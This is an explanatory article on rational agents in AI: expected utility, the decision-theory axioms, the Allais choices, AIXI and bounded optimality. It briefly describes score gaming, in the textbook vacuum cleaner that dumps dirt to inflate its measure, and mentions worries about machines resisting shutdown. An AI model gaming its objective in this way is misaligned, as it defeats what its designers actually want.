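# Rational agents in artificial intelligence and what they imply about AI goals

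## What a rational agent is

In artificial intelligence (AI), a rational agent is a system that picks the action with the highest expected score, given what it has perceived and what it already knows. Philosophers and economists had spent centuries studying how to act well when the outcome is uncertain, and AI researchers used their answer to define an intelligent machine. Many arguments about the dangers of advanced AI also start from a machine that maximizes some score, and concern what happens if the score is the wrong one or if people try to switch the machine off. Judging these arguments therefore requires knowing what the definition does and doesn't imply.

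### Agents, percepts and programs

An agent is anything that receives information from an environment and acts on that environment. The vocabulary for describing agents comes mostly from the field's standard textbook, *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, by the computer scientists Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig, particularly its chapter *Intelligent Agents*. A percept is what an agent's sensors take in at one moment, and a percept sequence is everything the agent has perceived so far. An action is whatever the agent does to the environment, such as a robot turning a wheel or a program writing a file.

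The agent function is a mathematical object that pairs every possible percept sequence with an action. One can picture it as a table with percept sequences in the left column and actions in the right. The agent program is the code that runs on physical hardware and produces those actions.

The textbook's vacuum-cleaner example shows how much smaller an agent's program can be than the equivalent table. The vacuum cleaner moves between two squares, A and B. It senses which square it is on and whether that square is dirty, so there are four possible percepts. If the square is dirty, it sucks up the dirt; otherwise it moves to the other square. A program for this takes three lines, while a table covering the first ten steps takes 4 + 4² + … + 4¹⁰ = 1,398,100 rows. For chess, Russell and Norvig estimate that the table would have at least 10¹⁵⁰ rows, and the observable universe has fewer than 10⁸⁰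 atoms. Filling in such a table is impractical, so the designer's job is to find a smallish program that behaves as the right table would.

The definition of an agent is broad enough to include a pocket calculator, whose percept is "2 + 2 =" and whose action is to display a 4. Russell and Norvig accept this, but add that viewing a calculator as an agent wouldn't help anyone understand it. They offer the term as a tool for analyzing systems, not as a way to divide the world into agents and non-agents.

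### The definition

Comparing agents requires a performance measure, an external standard for scoring the results of each agent's behavior. Russell and Norvig apply the measure to what happens in the environment, because an agent that graded itself could get a perfect score by deluding itself.

Their definition then runs as follows. Whatever an agent has perceived so far, it is rational if it picks the action that it can expect to score highest on the performance measure, going by the evidence in its percepts and by whatever knowledge it started with. What is rational at a given moment therefore depends on four things:

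- the performance measure
- what the agent already knows about its environment
- the actions open to it
- its percept sequence up to that moment

Whether a program is rational can change with the scoring rule, the environment, or what the agent knows, senses and can do, even if the code stays the same. Suppose the three-line vacuum program earns one point per clean square per step over 1,000 steps. If the machine has a built-in map and reliable sensors, can only move or suck, and works where clean squares stay clean, the program is rational, because no other agent can expect a higher score. If each move loses a point, the program does badly, because it keeps moving back and forth after both squares are clean. If dirt can reappear, a good agent has to check for it now and then, and if the agent has no map, it has to explore.

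The three-line program also contains no score, goal or picture of the future. It is still rational, because the definition concerns only behavior, not internal workings. Other designs contain a utility function, which assigns numbers to outcomes so that the agent's preferences follow the probability-weighted averages of those numbers. Russell and Norvig describe it as an internalized performance measure. If the utility function agrees with the external performance measure, an agent that maximizes the first also does well by the second, and whether they agree is a major concern in AI safety.

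### Expected utility, and one choice worked through

An agent with a utility function needs a rule for choosing when it can't be sure what its actions will lead to. The rule is to maximize expected utility, the average utility of an action's possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability:

EU(a) = Σₛ P(s | a, e) × U(s)

Here a is an action, e is the evidence so far, s runs over the possible outcomes, P(s | a, e) is the probability of outcome s given e if the agent does a, and U(s) is the utility of that outcome. The rational agent computes the expected utility of every action it could take, or behaves as though it had, and picks the action with the highest value.

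Suppose an agent can choose between a certain 5 units of utility and a gamble with a 90% chance of 10 units and a 10% chance of −50. The gamble has an expected utility of 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × (−50) = 9 − 5 = 4, so a rational agent takes the certain 5.

Nine times out of ten, that agent will then learn that the gamble would have paid 10, but it was still right to decline. An all-knowing agent would have taken the gamble in exactly those nine cases, but nobody can build an agent that sees the future. In Russell and Norvig's example, a man who crosses an empty street to greet a friend isn't irrational, even though a cargo door falls off a passing airliner and kills him.

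Success is also a poor guide to whether an agent is rational. An agent that gambles and wins gets twice as much as the cautious one, but it still chose badly, because over a hundred such choices the gambler can expect about 400 and the cautious agent gets 500. This judgment depends on the probabilities. The two options break even when the chance of winning is 55/60, a little under 92%, so an agent whose probability estimates are slightly off can choose the wrong one.

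An agent is still at fault for being ignorant when it could have looked. If it could see the result of the gamble before deciding, it would take the gamble when the result was 10 and choose the 5 otherwise, for an expected 0.9 × 10 + 0.1 × 5 = 9.5. Looking is therefore worth up to 4.5. Russell and Norvig count such information gathering as part of rationality, which is why a rational pedestrian looks both ways before crossing a busy road.

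### The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt

Someone has to choose the performance measure, and they can choose badly. In the textbook's best-known example, the designers score the vacuum cleaner by how much dirt it picks up in a shift. A rational machine can then clean the floor, dump the dirt back out, and repeat this until the shift ends.

Ten steps are enough to see the numbers, under these assumptions:

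- Squares A and B each start with one unit of dirt, and the machine starts on A with an empty bag.
- At each step it does one thing: move to the other square, suck, dump, or rest.
- Sucking always works and removes the unit on the current square. Dumping puts one unit from the bag onto the current square.
- No dirt arrives by other means, and moving and power cost nothing.
- "Dirt collected" counts every unit the machine sucks up, repeats included, with no deduction for dumping.
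- "Clean squares" is the number of clean squares at the end of each step, added up over the ten steps.

| Step | Honest machine | Clean squares | Dumping machine | Clean squares |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | suck | 1 | suck | 1 |
| 2 | move | 1 | move | 1 |
| 3 | suck | 2 | suck | 2 |
| 4 | rest | 2 | dump | 1 |
| 5 | rest | 2 | suck | 2 |
| 6 | rest | 2 | dump | 1 |
| 7 | rest | 2 | suck | 2 |
| 8 | rest | 2 | dump | 1 |
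| 9 | rest | 2 | suck | 2 |
| 10 | rest | 2 | rest | 2 |
| **Total** | **dirt collected: 2** | **18** | **dirt collected: 5** | **15** |

By dirt collected, the dumping machine wins 5 to 2. By clean squares, it loses 15 to 18.

The dumping machine is working correctly. Each suck leaves the square clean, so a machine has to do something else before it can collect dirt again, and no machine could collect more than 5 in ten steps. The dumper collects 5, so by that measure it is perfectly rational, and the machine that doesn't dump performs poorly. A machine that stayed on square A, alternately sucking and dumping, would also collect 5, though its clean-square total would fall to 6. If only dirt collected counts, that machine is just as good as the dumper in the table.

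Russell and Norvig therefore advise scoring what one wants to be true of the environment, rather than how one thinks the agent should behave. This advice is sound and fixes this case, but it leaves some choices open. As they point out, a machine that always does a mediocre job can produce the same average cleanliness as one that alternates between intense cleaning and long breaks, and someone still has to decide which is better. Russell has since developed this difficulty into a general objection to giving machines fixed objectives.

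### From Aristotle to von Neumann and Morgenstern

The oldest part of the idea is that reason chooses means and takes the end as given. The textbook's opening chapter, *Introduction*, quotes Aristotle on this at some length. In his example, a doctor doesn't deliberate about whether to heal. He assumes that end, asks what would bring it about, then what would bring *that* about, and works backward until he reaches something he can do now. This procedure is close to an algorithm, but it gives no way to choose when several means would achieve the end, or when none is certain to.

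Accounts of rationality began to address uncertainty in the seventeenth century. In *Logic* (1662), Arnauld and Nicole argued that it is foolish to wait for certainty in human affairs, and that a sensible person accepts what is more probable. For example, if 999 in 1,000 contracts signed by two notaries are honestly dated, one should believe that a given contract is too, unless something particular about the case suggests otherwise. Russell (2022), in *If We Succeed*, credits Arnauld with the step from this rule about belief to a rule about action, which is to weigh the value of each outcome by its probability and choose the action with the best average.

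Mathematicians at first measured the value of a gamble by its average payoff in money. In 1738 the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli, in *Exposition of a New Theory on the Measurement of Risk*, imagined a very poor man with a lottery ticket that was equally likely to pay 20,000 ducats or nothing, an average of 10,000. Bernoulli thought the man would be sensible to sell it for 9,000, and that a rich man would be foolish not to buy it at that price. If both are right, they can't be averaging the same quantity. He proposed that they average utility, and that a small gain adds utility in inverse proportion to what a person already has, which makes utility the logarithm of wealth. By that formula the ticket is worth about 1,318 ducats to a man who has 100, and about 9,545 to a man who has 100,000.

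Bernoulli's logarithm was a guess about people, and he admitted exceptions, such as a rich prisoner who needs a particular sum to buy his freedom. In 1944 the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern gave the theory a more general basis by proving that any agent whose preferences meet a few consistency conditions acts as if it maximizes the expected value of some utility function.

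### Why AI took the idea up

AI had an obvious alternative, which was to copy people. Some of its pioneers tried. Allen Newell and Herbert Simon designed their General Problem Solver, an early program for solving puzzles, to imitate human problem-solving, and they cared less about whether it got the right answer than about whether its steps matched those of people working on the same puzzles. (It also happened to run Aristotle's procedure, some 2,300 years late.)

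*Introduction* argues against copying human behavior, partly on mathematical grounds. Rationality has a precise definition, from which one can derive designs that provably meet it. Human behavior is defined only as the sum of what humans do, and it suits one particular environment. Russell (2017), in *Defining Intelligence*, adds that much of it is an accident of evolution, and that nobody has shown the human arrangement to be the best one. *Introduction* compares the problem to flight, which the Wright brothers and others achieved after they stopped imitating birds and started using wind tunnels and studying aerodynamics.

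Rationality also prevailed over a closer alternative, the project of building machines that reason by correct logic. An agent sometimes has to act when no action is provably right, and some rational actions, such as pulling one's hand off a hot stove, involve no inference.

These are good reasons for an engineer to prefer a clear target, but they are not evidence that a machine must be built around a utility function to perform well. The flight comparison also makes the approach look a little better than it is, since everyone agrees on what it means for an aircraft to stay up.

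When the field made this choice depends on how strictly one defines "rational". Russell and Subramanian (1995) wrote in *Provably Bounded-Optimal Agents* that AI had rested on perfect rationality since its inception. The historical notes in *Intelligent Agents* call rationality a peripheral interest in AI until the mid-1980s. The two accounts are compatible if the early field had only Aristotle's half of the idea. Russell describes the old standard as a logical goal and a plan guaranteed to reach it, without probabilities or trade-offs. The expected-utility version arrived with probability theory, and the textbook's notes give most of the credit to a 1988 book by the computer scientist Judea Pearl.

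### The standard model

Russell calls the resulting practice the standard model. Designers give a machine a fixed, known objective, and the machine optimizes it. This objective takes a different form in each branch of the field.

In search, the designers supply a cost for each action and a test for whether a situation counts as the goal. The program looks for the sequence of actions that reaches the goal at the lowest total cost. Route-finding software, for example, looks for the roads that lead to the destination in the fewest minutes.

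Control engineers define a penalty that grows with the gap between a system's actual and desired states, then design a controller that keeps the total penalty over time as low as they can. A thermostat is a crude household example.

In reinforcement learning, the designers supply a reward function, which scores each step or outcome of the system's behavior, and a discount factor γ between 0 and 1. The system learns a policy, a rule for choosing actions, by trying actions and observing the rewards. The aim is to find the policy with the highest expected value of r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + …, where r₁ is the first reward and r₂ the next. The choice of γ can change which option is better. Poole and Mackworth (2026), in *The Essence of Intelligence is Appropriate Action*, ask how one would compare a million dollars this week and nothing afterward with $1,000 a week forever. The discounted weekly payments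 add up to 1,000/(1 − γ). With γ at 0.99 that is $100,000, far less than the million, but with γ at 0.9995 it is $2 million. Because γ specifies how much the future is worth, it is part of the objective, and Poole and Mackworth accordingly insist that engineers should not simply tune it until the system performs well.

Neighboring fields work the same way. Statisticians minimize an expected loss, and economists maximize the utility of individuals or the welfare of groups. In each case, a person writes down the objective beforehand, and the method optimizes it as given.

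The field still teaches the rational agent model. Poole and Mackworth (2026) define AI as the study of computational agents that act appropriately, and Helmert's *Rational Agents* (2026) opens a university course at Basel with the same framework of agent, environment and performance measure. The model describes less well how people make the most capable systems. According to Hindustan Times' *AI that learns from humans is picking up our survival instinct*, Russell told the newspaper's Leadership Summit that the field had aimed for rational behavior from the late 1950s until about 2020, when it began training machines to imitate people instead.

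## Utility functions and the theorem behind them

The numbers in a utility function must put outcomes in the agent's order of preference, and their averages must match its preferences among gambles. Suppose Ana would most like to spend Saturday at the beach, next at a museum, and least of all at home. The numbers 3, 2 and 1 fit that order, and so do 100, 2 and 1. But a coin flip between the beach and home averages 2 with the first set, the same as the museum, and 50.5 with the second, far more than the museum. At most one of these sets can describe how Ana chooses among gambles. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem gives the conditions under which a suitable set exists, and its proof shows how to find one.

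### The four axioms

The theorem is about preferences among lotteries. A lottery is a list of outcomes with a probability for each, and a guaranteed outcome counts as a lottery with probability 1. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out four conditions, or axioms, on these preferences. In each axiom, A, B and C can be outcomes or lotteries.

Completeness means that for any two options A and B, the agent prefers A, prefers B or is indifferent between them. A customer with complete preferences may prefer tea, prefer coffee or like them equally, but must have some view of how they compare.

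Transitivity means that if A is at least as good as B, and B is at least as good as C, then A is at least as good as C. In *Money-Pump Arguments*, Gustafsson (2022) describes a coffee drinker who breaks this rule. She can't taste the difference that one lump of sugar makes, so to cut down on sugar she prefers one lump to two, and two to three. But she can taste the difference between one lump and three, and she prefers three. No numbers fit her preferences, because the number for one lump would have to be higher than itself.

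Continuity requires that if an agent prefers A to B and B to C, there is some probability p at which it is indifferent between getting B for certain and a gamble that gives A with probability p and C otherwise. This excludes any outcome so bad that the agent would refuse even the smallest chance of it. Many people think they would never risk their lives for $10, yet, as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, they would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill. Russell and Song, in *Rational Decisions*, a lecture for Berkeley's AI course, give the example of a person who is indifferent between paying $50 and facing a one-in-a-million chance of instant death.

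Independence means that mixing the same third option into two others doesn't change which one the agent prefers. The agent finds A at least as good as B exactly when it finds "A with probability p, otherwise C" at least as good as "B with probability p, otherwise C", for any C and any p above zero. Suppose a customer prefers tea to coffee, but the café may have run out of hot water, in which case the waiter will bring juice. The customer should still order tea, because the chance of juice is the same either way.

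### The theorem, and a utility function built by hand

The theorem holds in both directions. If an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms, there is a utility function whose expected value ranks every lottery as the agent does. Conversely, if an agent ranks lotteries by the expected value of some utility function, its preferences satisfy all four axioms. The converse is easier to prove, because expected utilities are ordinary numbers, which can always be ranked without cycles. It also means that if an agent violates any axiom even once, no utility function fits the agent's preferences.

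To find Ana's utility function, we assign a utility of 1 to the beach, her best outcome, and 0 to home, her worst. We then offer her a choice between the museum for certain and a gamble between the beach and home, and adjust the probability of the beach until she is indifferent. By continuity, such a probability exists. If it is 70%, the museum has a utility of 0.7.

We can use these numbers to predict choices that Ana has never faced. Suppose plan X is a coin flip between the beach and home, and plan Y is an 80% chance of the museum and a 20% chance of home.

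EU(X) = 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.5

EU(Y) = 0.8 × 0.7 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.56

Ana should choose Y, even though it gives her no chance of going to the beach.

This prediction follows from the axioms. Ana likes the museum exactly as much as a 70% chance of the beach, so by independence, replacing the museum with that gamble makes plan Y no better or worse. Plan Y then offers a 0.8 × 0.7 = 56% chance of the beach, and home otherwise, while X offers a 50% chance of the beach. Multiplying the chances also assumes that Ana cares only about the overall probabilities, not about how many stages the gamble has. Poole and Mackworth's *Foundations of Computational Agents* (2023), an AI textbook, nicknames this condition "no fun in gambling". With more outcomes, one asks the same question about each outcome between the best and the worst, and every lottery then reduces to some chance of the best outcome, and the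 worst otherwise.

### Why the scale is arbitrary

The endpoints 0 and 1 were chosen for convenience. Multiplying Ana's utilities by 4 and adding 1 gives 1 for home, 3.8 for the museum and 5 for the beach. Plan X now averages 3 and plan Y 3.24, so Ana still prefers Y. Any function u′ = a × u + b, with a above zero, represents the same preferences, and no other function does. Squaring the original numbers, for example, keeps the three outcomes in order, but it lowers the museum to 0.49 and plan Y to 0.392, which puts Y below X. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) compares choosing a utility scale to choosing between Celsius and Fahrenheit, which have different zero points and different-sized degrees.

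On every permitted scale, the museum's utility is 70% of the way from that of home to that of the beach. But it makes no sense to ask whether Ana likes the beach twice as much as something else, because the answer changes with the zero point. Adding her utilities to another person's requires further assumptions, because two people can agree about every gamble even if the outcomes range from torture to bliss for one of them and from bad to quite bad for the other.

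### Savage: probabilities from preferences

Ana knew the odds of each plan, but most decisions don't come with odds. A mountaineer deciding whether to try for a summit may have weather statistics for the region, and still has to judge how well they apply to that day. In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage proved a theorem for such cases. His agent chooses among acts, and each act leads to a particular outcome in each possible state of the world. If the agent's preferences satisfy his axioms, which include close relatives of von Neumann and Morgenstern's, then there is a utility function u and exactly one probability function P such that the agent ranks acts by

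U(f) = Σₛ P(s) × u(f(s))

where f(s) is the outcome of act f in state s.

Savage's theorem derives probabilities as well as utilities from preferences. Someone who would rather win a prize if it rains tomorrow than if a fair coin lands heads evidently gives rain a probability above 1/2. Someone who is indifferent between winning the prize if it rains and winning it if the coin lands heads twice in a row gives rain a probability of 1/4.

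This inference works only if the prize is worth the same to her in any weather, and if a different prize wouldn't change which event she bet on. Savage has an axiom for each condition, and they can be awkward to meet. Lemonade is better on a hot day, so to keep the outcome's value fixed, it has to be described as "lemonade in hot weather". But the theorem also requires her to have preferences over every possible pairing of states with outcomes, including an act that produces "lemonade in hot weather" on a cold day.

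### Computing utilities, acting as if, and ought

"This agent maximizes expected utility" can mean that the agent computes expected utilities and picks the highest, that it acts as if it did, or that it ought to. Stefánsson notes in *The Economics and Philosophy of Risk* that economists use the theory to explain, predict and prescribe choices. These different uses make the three meanings easy to confuse. The theorems establish only that an agent whose preferences satisfy the axioms acts *as if* it maximized expected utility.

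The theorem doesn't show that an agent whose choices fit a utility function computes utilities. Russell and Song give the example of a lookup table that plays perfect tic-tac-toe. Like the three-line vacuum program, it contains no utilities. Two programs can make the same choices even if only one of them computes utilities, so one must look inside a program to find out whether it does.

The theorem also derives utility from preferences, so plan Y has a higher utility because of what Ana prefers. Von Neumann and Morgenstern, in *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior*, accept that they have practically defined utility as the quantity that can be averaged in this way. Some philosophers think that utility also measures something real, such as strength of desire, while others consider it a convenient summary of preferences. The same question arises about Savage's probabilities. According to the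 Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory*, the derived numbers need not match an agent's actual beliefs and desires, although the simplest explanation of consistent preferences may be that they do.

In experiments, people often don't act as if they were maximizing expected utility. Poole and Mackworth describe one by the psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman, about a disease expected to kill 600 people. When the choice was between saving 200 people for certain and a one-in-three chance of saving all 600, 72% chose the certain option. When the same options were described as 400 people dying for certain and a one-in-three chance that nobody would die, 22% chose it. Poole and Mackworth still base their artificial agents on utility theory, because a theory that predicts people's behavior better isn't necessarily a better basis for designing a machine.

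The claim that an agent *ought* to maximize expected utility needs a separate argument that rationality requires the axioms. Gustafsson argues that an otherwise rational agent who violates completeness, transitivity or independence could end up paying for something it could have kept for free. He offers only something close to this argument for continuity.

### The Allais choices

The French economist Maurice Allais published the best-known challenge to independence in 1953. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prize depends on the number.

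| | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–34 | Tickets 35–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | $0 | $2,500 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 2 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $2,400 |
| Gamble 3 | $0 | $2,500 | $0 |
| Gamble 4 | $2,400 | $2,400 | $0 |

Many people prefer gamble 2 to gamble 1, because they would rather have a sure $2,400 than risk winning nothing. Many of them also prefer gamble 3 to gamble 4, because they will probably win nothing either way and may as well try for the larger prize.

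No utility function allows both preferences. Set the utility of $0 at 0, which the free choice of starting point permits. Preferring gamble 2 to gamble 1 then means that

u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500) + 0.66 × u($2,400)

and subtracting 0.66 × u($2,400) from both sides leaves 0.34 × u($2,400) > 0.33 × u($2,500). Preferring gamble 3 to gamble 4 means exactly the opposite, that 0.33 × u($2,500) > 0.34 × u($2,400). The table shows where independence fails. Within each pair, tickets 35–100 pay the same whichever gamble one picks, so by independence they shouldn't affect the choice, and without them the two pairs are identical.

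One response is that people who choose this way are making a mistake. Another is to describe the outcomes more fully. Winning nothing after turning down a sure $2,400 brings regret, so "$0 and regret" may be a different outcome from plain $0. If it is, the contradiction disappears. But with enough freedom to redescribe outcomes, one can make any behavior fit some utility function.

The philosopher Lara Buchak instead changes the rule for combining utilities. Her theory, set out in *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, starts with the utility of the worst outcome and adds the increase in utility from each outcome to the next better one, multiplied by r(p), where p is the probability of doing at least that well and r is a function that expresses the agent's attitude to risk. If r(p) = p, the result is ordinary expected utility. If r(p) = p¹·³, which gives less weight to unlikely improvements,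 and utility equals dollars, gamble 1 is worth about 2,393 and gamble 2 is worth 2,400, while gamble 3 is worth about 592 and gamble 4 about 590. The agent therefore prefers gamble 2 to gamble 1 and gamble 3 to gamble 4, as Allais described. This shows that an agent can violate independence while consistently applying a precise rule, though whether it can do so rationally remains in dispute.

### Options that are hard to compare

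An example from *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* tests completeness. Someone choosing between a military career and the priesthood prefers neither. If she were indifferent, a slightly higher military salary would make her prefer the military, just as a dollar's difference in price would decide between two identical cans of soup. But she may well prefer the better-paid military career to the original one and still have no preference between it and the priesthood.

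This is a preferential gap, meaning that the agent prefers neither option and still prefers neither when one gets slightly better or worse. A single utility function can't represent it. If the two careers had equal utilities, the raise would make her prefer the military, and if their utilities differed, she would have preferred one even before the raise.

Poole and Mackworth defend completeness by arguing that an agent has to act, and by acting it explicitly or implicitly prefers one outcome to another. This is convincing if "preference" just means what the agent picks, but not if it means a judgment about which option is better, since someone can pick a career without having made that judgment. The economist Robert Aumann called completeness "perhaps the most questionable" of the axioms, as quoted in *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023). Aumann showed in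 1962 that part of the theorem survives without it. There is still a utility function that gives a higher expected value to whatever the agent prefers, but a higher value no longer implies a preference. One can then represent the agent by a set of utility functions, which disagree about how to rank two options when the agent neither prefers one nor is indifferent between them.

Giving up completeness can also cause trouble for independence. In one of Lederman's examples, a shopper has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four apples while losing two oranges. She also has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four oranges while losing two apples. A coin flip between these trades gives her, on average, one more apple and one more orange, which she would certainly like. Yet however the coin lands, she doesn't prefer the result to what she had. It seems odd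 to prefer a gamble when one prefers none of its possible results. Lederman proves that a principle forbidding this conflicts with independence if preferences have enough gaps of this kind and some other plausible conditions hold.

### What the theorem leaves open

The axioms constrain how an agent's preferences relate to one another but place almost no limits on what it prefers. An agent that satisfies them can be selfish or generous, with important or trivial goals. It can care about how it acts as well as what happens afterward, since a description of an outcome can include the fact that the agent lied to bring it about. An absolute prohibition is harder to include. An agent that refuses to accept any chance of killing an innocent person, however small the chance and however large the benefit, violates continuity, and almost every action carries some such chance.

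Poole and Mackworth write that, within these limits, rationality imposes no conditions on what the utility function looks like. The theorem gives no reason to expect a more intelligent agent to have better goals. The vacuum cleaner that dumps its dirt can satisfy all four axioms, as can one that prefers clean floors.

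## Rationality with limited computing power

The axioms leave out the work of choosing. Ana could compare her Saturday plans with a little arithmetic, but Savage saw that his theory could require much more. Suppose someone has to bet on a remote digit of π. The digit follows from things the bettor already knows, so complying with the theory means computing it, even if the computation costs more than the prize. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality*, Savage wondered whether the theory could account for that cost, and suspected that trying to make it do so would lead to paradox.

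The problem arises in chess as well as in odd bets. Both players can see the whole board, but Russell points out that no machine can maximize utility even there, because there are far too many lines of play to examine. Faster hardware helps only up to a point. In *From AGI to ASI*, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) list limits that apply to any machine, such as the speed of light, the energy that computing requires, and the fact that some problems are hard for every possible algorithm. They add that many of the results about hard problems concern the worst case, and that approximate solutions often do well.

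### AIXI, or rationality with free computing

In 2000 the computer scientist Marcus Hutter described what an agent would do if computing cost nothing. His agent, AIXI, acts in cycles. In each one it takes an action, then receives an observation and a reward. It starts out knowing nothing about its environment, so it considers every environment that a computer program could simulate. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, gives the rule for its action in cycle k:

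aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] × Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. Each q is a program that might be the environment, and ℓ(q) is its length in bits. Every extra bit halves a program's weight, so simpler environments get more weight. The last sum includes only programs that, given AIXI's actions, would produce exactly the observations and rewards in question, including those already received, so one wrong output rules out a program permanently. The square brackets contain the total reward from now until the last cycle, m. The alternating sums and maximums cover every possible future, averaging over what the environment might do and picking the best action at each step.

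Suppose only two programs remain, 10 and 12 bits long. Their weights, 2⁻¹⁰ and 2⁻¹², are in the ratio 4 to 1, so AIXI gives them probabilities of 80% and 20%. In its final cycle, it can press a left button, which gives a reward of 1 if the shorter program is the true one, or a right button, which gives a reward of 5 if the longer program is. Either button gives 0 otherwise. The expected rewards are 0.8 for the left button and 1 for the right, so AIXI presses the right button.

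Genewein and colleagues explain that AIXI is optimal in the sense that no agent has a higher expected reward averaged over all computable environments with these weights, though other agents can beat it in particular environments. A bad choice of weights can make it perform very badly. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* describes a "dogmatic prior", which makes AIXI nearly certain that it will get zero reward forever if it departs from some arbitrary policy. If that policy is to sit still, AIXI may never move and so never find out that moving was safe.

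No computer can run AIXI, because its formula adds up infinitely many programs and no general method can tell whether a given program will ever produce its next output. *On the Computability of AIXI* (2015) proves that no algorithm can approximate AIXI in its standard form by repeatedly improving its answer, though an algorithm can do this for a version whose choices may be slightly worse than the best. AIXI also considers only computable environments, which excludes any world that contains AIXI itself.

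The theory does describe how much an agent could learn from its data. *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence* (Hutter, 2003) gives the example of a message encrypted with RSA, a common encryption method. The public key determines the two prime numbers needed to decrypt the message, so AIXI needs hardly any further information to read it. Finding those primes may take a huge amount of computing, but AIXI has unlimited computing power. Because the ideal ignores computing limits, it also leaves out the benefit of doing a long calculation once and reusing the result, as *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) points out.

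### Russell's four definitions

Russell wanted a definition of rationality that a real machine could meet. Russell and Subramanian compare four candidates.

A perfectly rational agent maximizes expected utility at every instant. But choosing an action takes time, and the world changes in the meantime, so no such agent exists outside trivial environments.

An agent with calculative rationality eventually returns the action that would have been right when it started thinking. Much of early AI aimed for this, in the hope that engineers could speed the programs up later. But a calculatively rational chess program might take 10⁵⁰ times too long to find its move and lose on time.

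The obvious solution is for the agent to choose what to think about as carefully as it chooses its actions. This is metalevel rationality, which the statistician I. J. Good called "type II" rationality. The agent should think for another second only if the expected benefit outweighs the time lost. Russell used this idea to control how a chess program looks ahead. For example, the program has little reason to plan how to exploit a bad reply that its opponent is unlikely to make. Rough versions of the method work well, but the full version still requires too much computation, because working out which calculation is most valuable is itself a calculation, often a harder one than the original problem.

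Bounded optimality moves the choice from actions and thoughts to programs. A designer picks one program, which then produces all the machine's thinking and acting. Formally, the bounded-optimal program is

l_opt = argmax V(l, M, **E**), over all programs l in L_M

where M is the machine, L_M is the finite set of programs it can run, and **E** is a class of environments with a probability for each. V is the expected utility of what happens when M runs l in those environments. It includes the cost of thinking automatically, because a chess program that thinks for too long loses the game.

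A computer with 8 megabytes of memory can hold 2^(2²⁶) different programs, a number with about 20 million digits. Most of them don't play legal chess, but because the set is finite, at least one must have the best expected result under tournament rules. Russell and Subramanian wrote that they could not yet identify it.

### Sorting mail against the clock

They could find the best program for simpler machines. In one example, a machine has three procedures for choosing an action. The fast one takes 2 seconds and gives an answer worth 0.2 on average, the medium one takes 5 seconds for 0.5, and the slow one takes 7 seconds for 0.7. A deadline arrives at a random moment between 0 and 10 seconds, and the machine then uses the best answer it has. Suppose it runs the fast procedure and then the medium one. The deadline has a 50% chance of falling between seconds 2 and 7, when only the fast answer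 is ready, and a 30% chance of falling later, when the medium answer is ready too. The program's value is therefore 0.5 × 0.2 + 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.25. The same calculation gives the value of every other sensible program, including on a machine that runs twice as fast.

| Program | Value | Value at double speed |
|---|---|---|
| fast | 0.16 | 0.18 |
| medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
| slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| fast, medium | 0.25 | 0.375 |
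| fast, slow | 0.21 | 0.455 |
| medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.455 |
| fast, medium, slow | 0.25 | 0.435 |

The slow procedure gives the best answers, but running it alone is a mistake on the original machine. On a machine twice as fast, running it alone ties for first place. The environment and the utility function are the same in both columns, so the best program depends on the hardware.

Russell and Subramanian then simulated a mail sorter that has to read each zip code before the next letter arrives. They gave it 40 neural networks, and the slower ones were more accurate. The sorter performed best at about six letters a minute. At that rate, the best sequence of networks did about 7% better than the best single network on the same hardware. The sequence's advantage grew as the arrival times became less regular.

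It is awkward to build a theory on programs that stop being optimal whenever someone upgrades the machine, so Russell and Subramanian also define asymptotic bounded optimality, which ignores constant factors in speed or memory. A program has this property if, on a machine k times faster, it does at least as well as any other program does on the original machine, in the worst case and in all sufficiently complex environments. The factor k must stay the same however complex the environment gets. Computer scientists judge ordinary algorithms in much the same way.

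Under the looser standard, one universal program can serve many kinds of deadline. It runs the best program for a 1-second deadline, then the best for 2 seconds, 4 seconds, 8 seconds and so on. With the three procedures above, it does nothing for the 1-second deadline, runs the fast procedure for 2 seconds and again for 4, and runs the slow one for 8. On a machine four times faster, it has the fast answer after half a second and the slow one after 2.75 seconds. The program "fast, medium" has its answers after 2 and 7 seconds on the original machine, so the universal program is never behind it. A factor of four is enough because the earlier runs at most double the total time, and a deadline between two powers of two at most doubles it again.

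This program still needs a rule for when to stop. If no signal marks the deadline, Russell and Subramanian give the program an "aspiration level", and it stops at the first answer that reaches that level.

### Satisficing and resource rationality

The aspiration level comes from Herbert Simon, whose General Problem Solver imitated human reasoning. In the 1950s he argued that economists should replace their perfectly rational agent with one that has limited information and limited ability to compute. He called this bounded rationality. His best-known proposal was satisficing, which means going through the options and taking the first one that is good enough.

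Satisficing, or taking the first option that is good enough, can be the optimal program. Suppose a seller receives offers that are equally likely to be anywhere from $0 to $100, and each new offer costs her $2 to obtain. If she takes the first offer of at least $80, she needs five offers on average, which cost $10, and sells for $90 on average, so she nets $80. No rule does better on average. A threshold of $90 would net her $75, and a threshold of $50 would net her $71.

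The difficulty with satisficing is how to set the threshold. Russell and Subramanian credit Simon's work with describing real decision-makers, but object that it gave no general advice on design, because it could adjust the aspiration level but not the agent's structure. Many economists treated bounded rationality as ordinary optimization that also counts the resources spent on deciding. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, this misses Simon's question of what procedures people actually use to get by. Satisficing to save effort also differs from limiting optimization as a safety measure, because a satisficing threshold can be very demanding.

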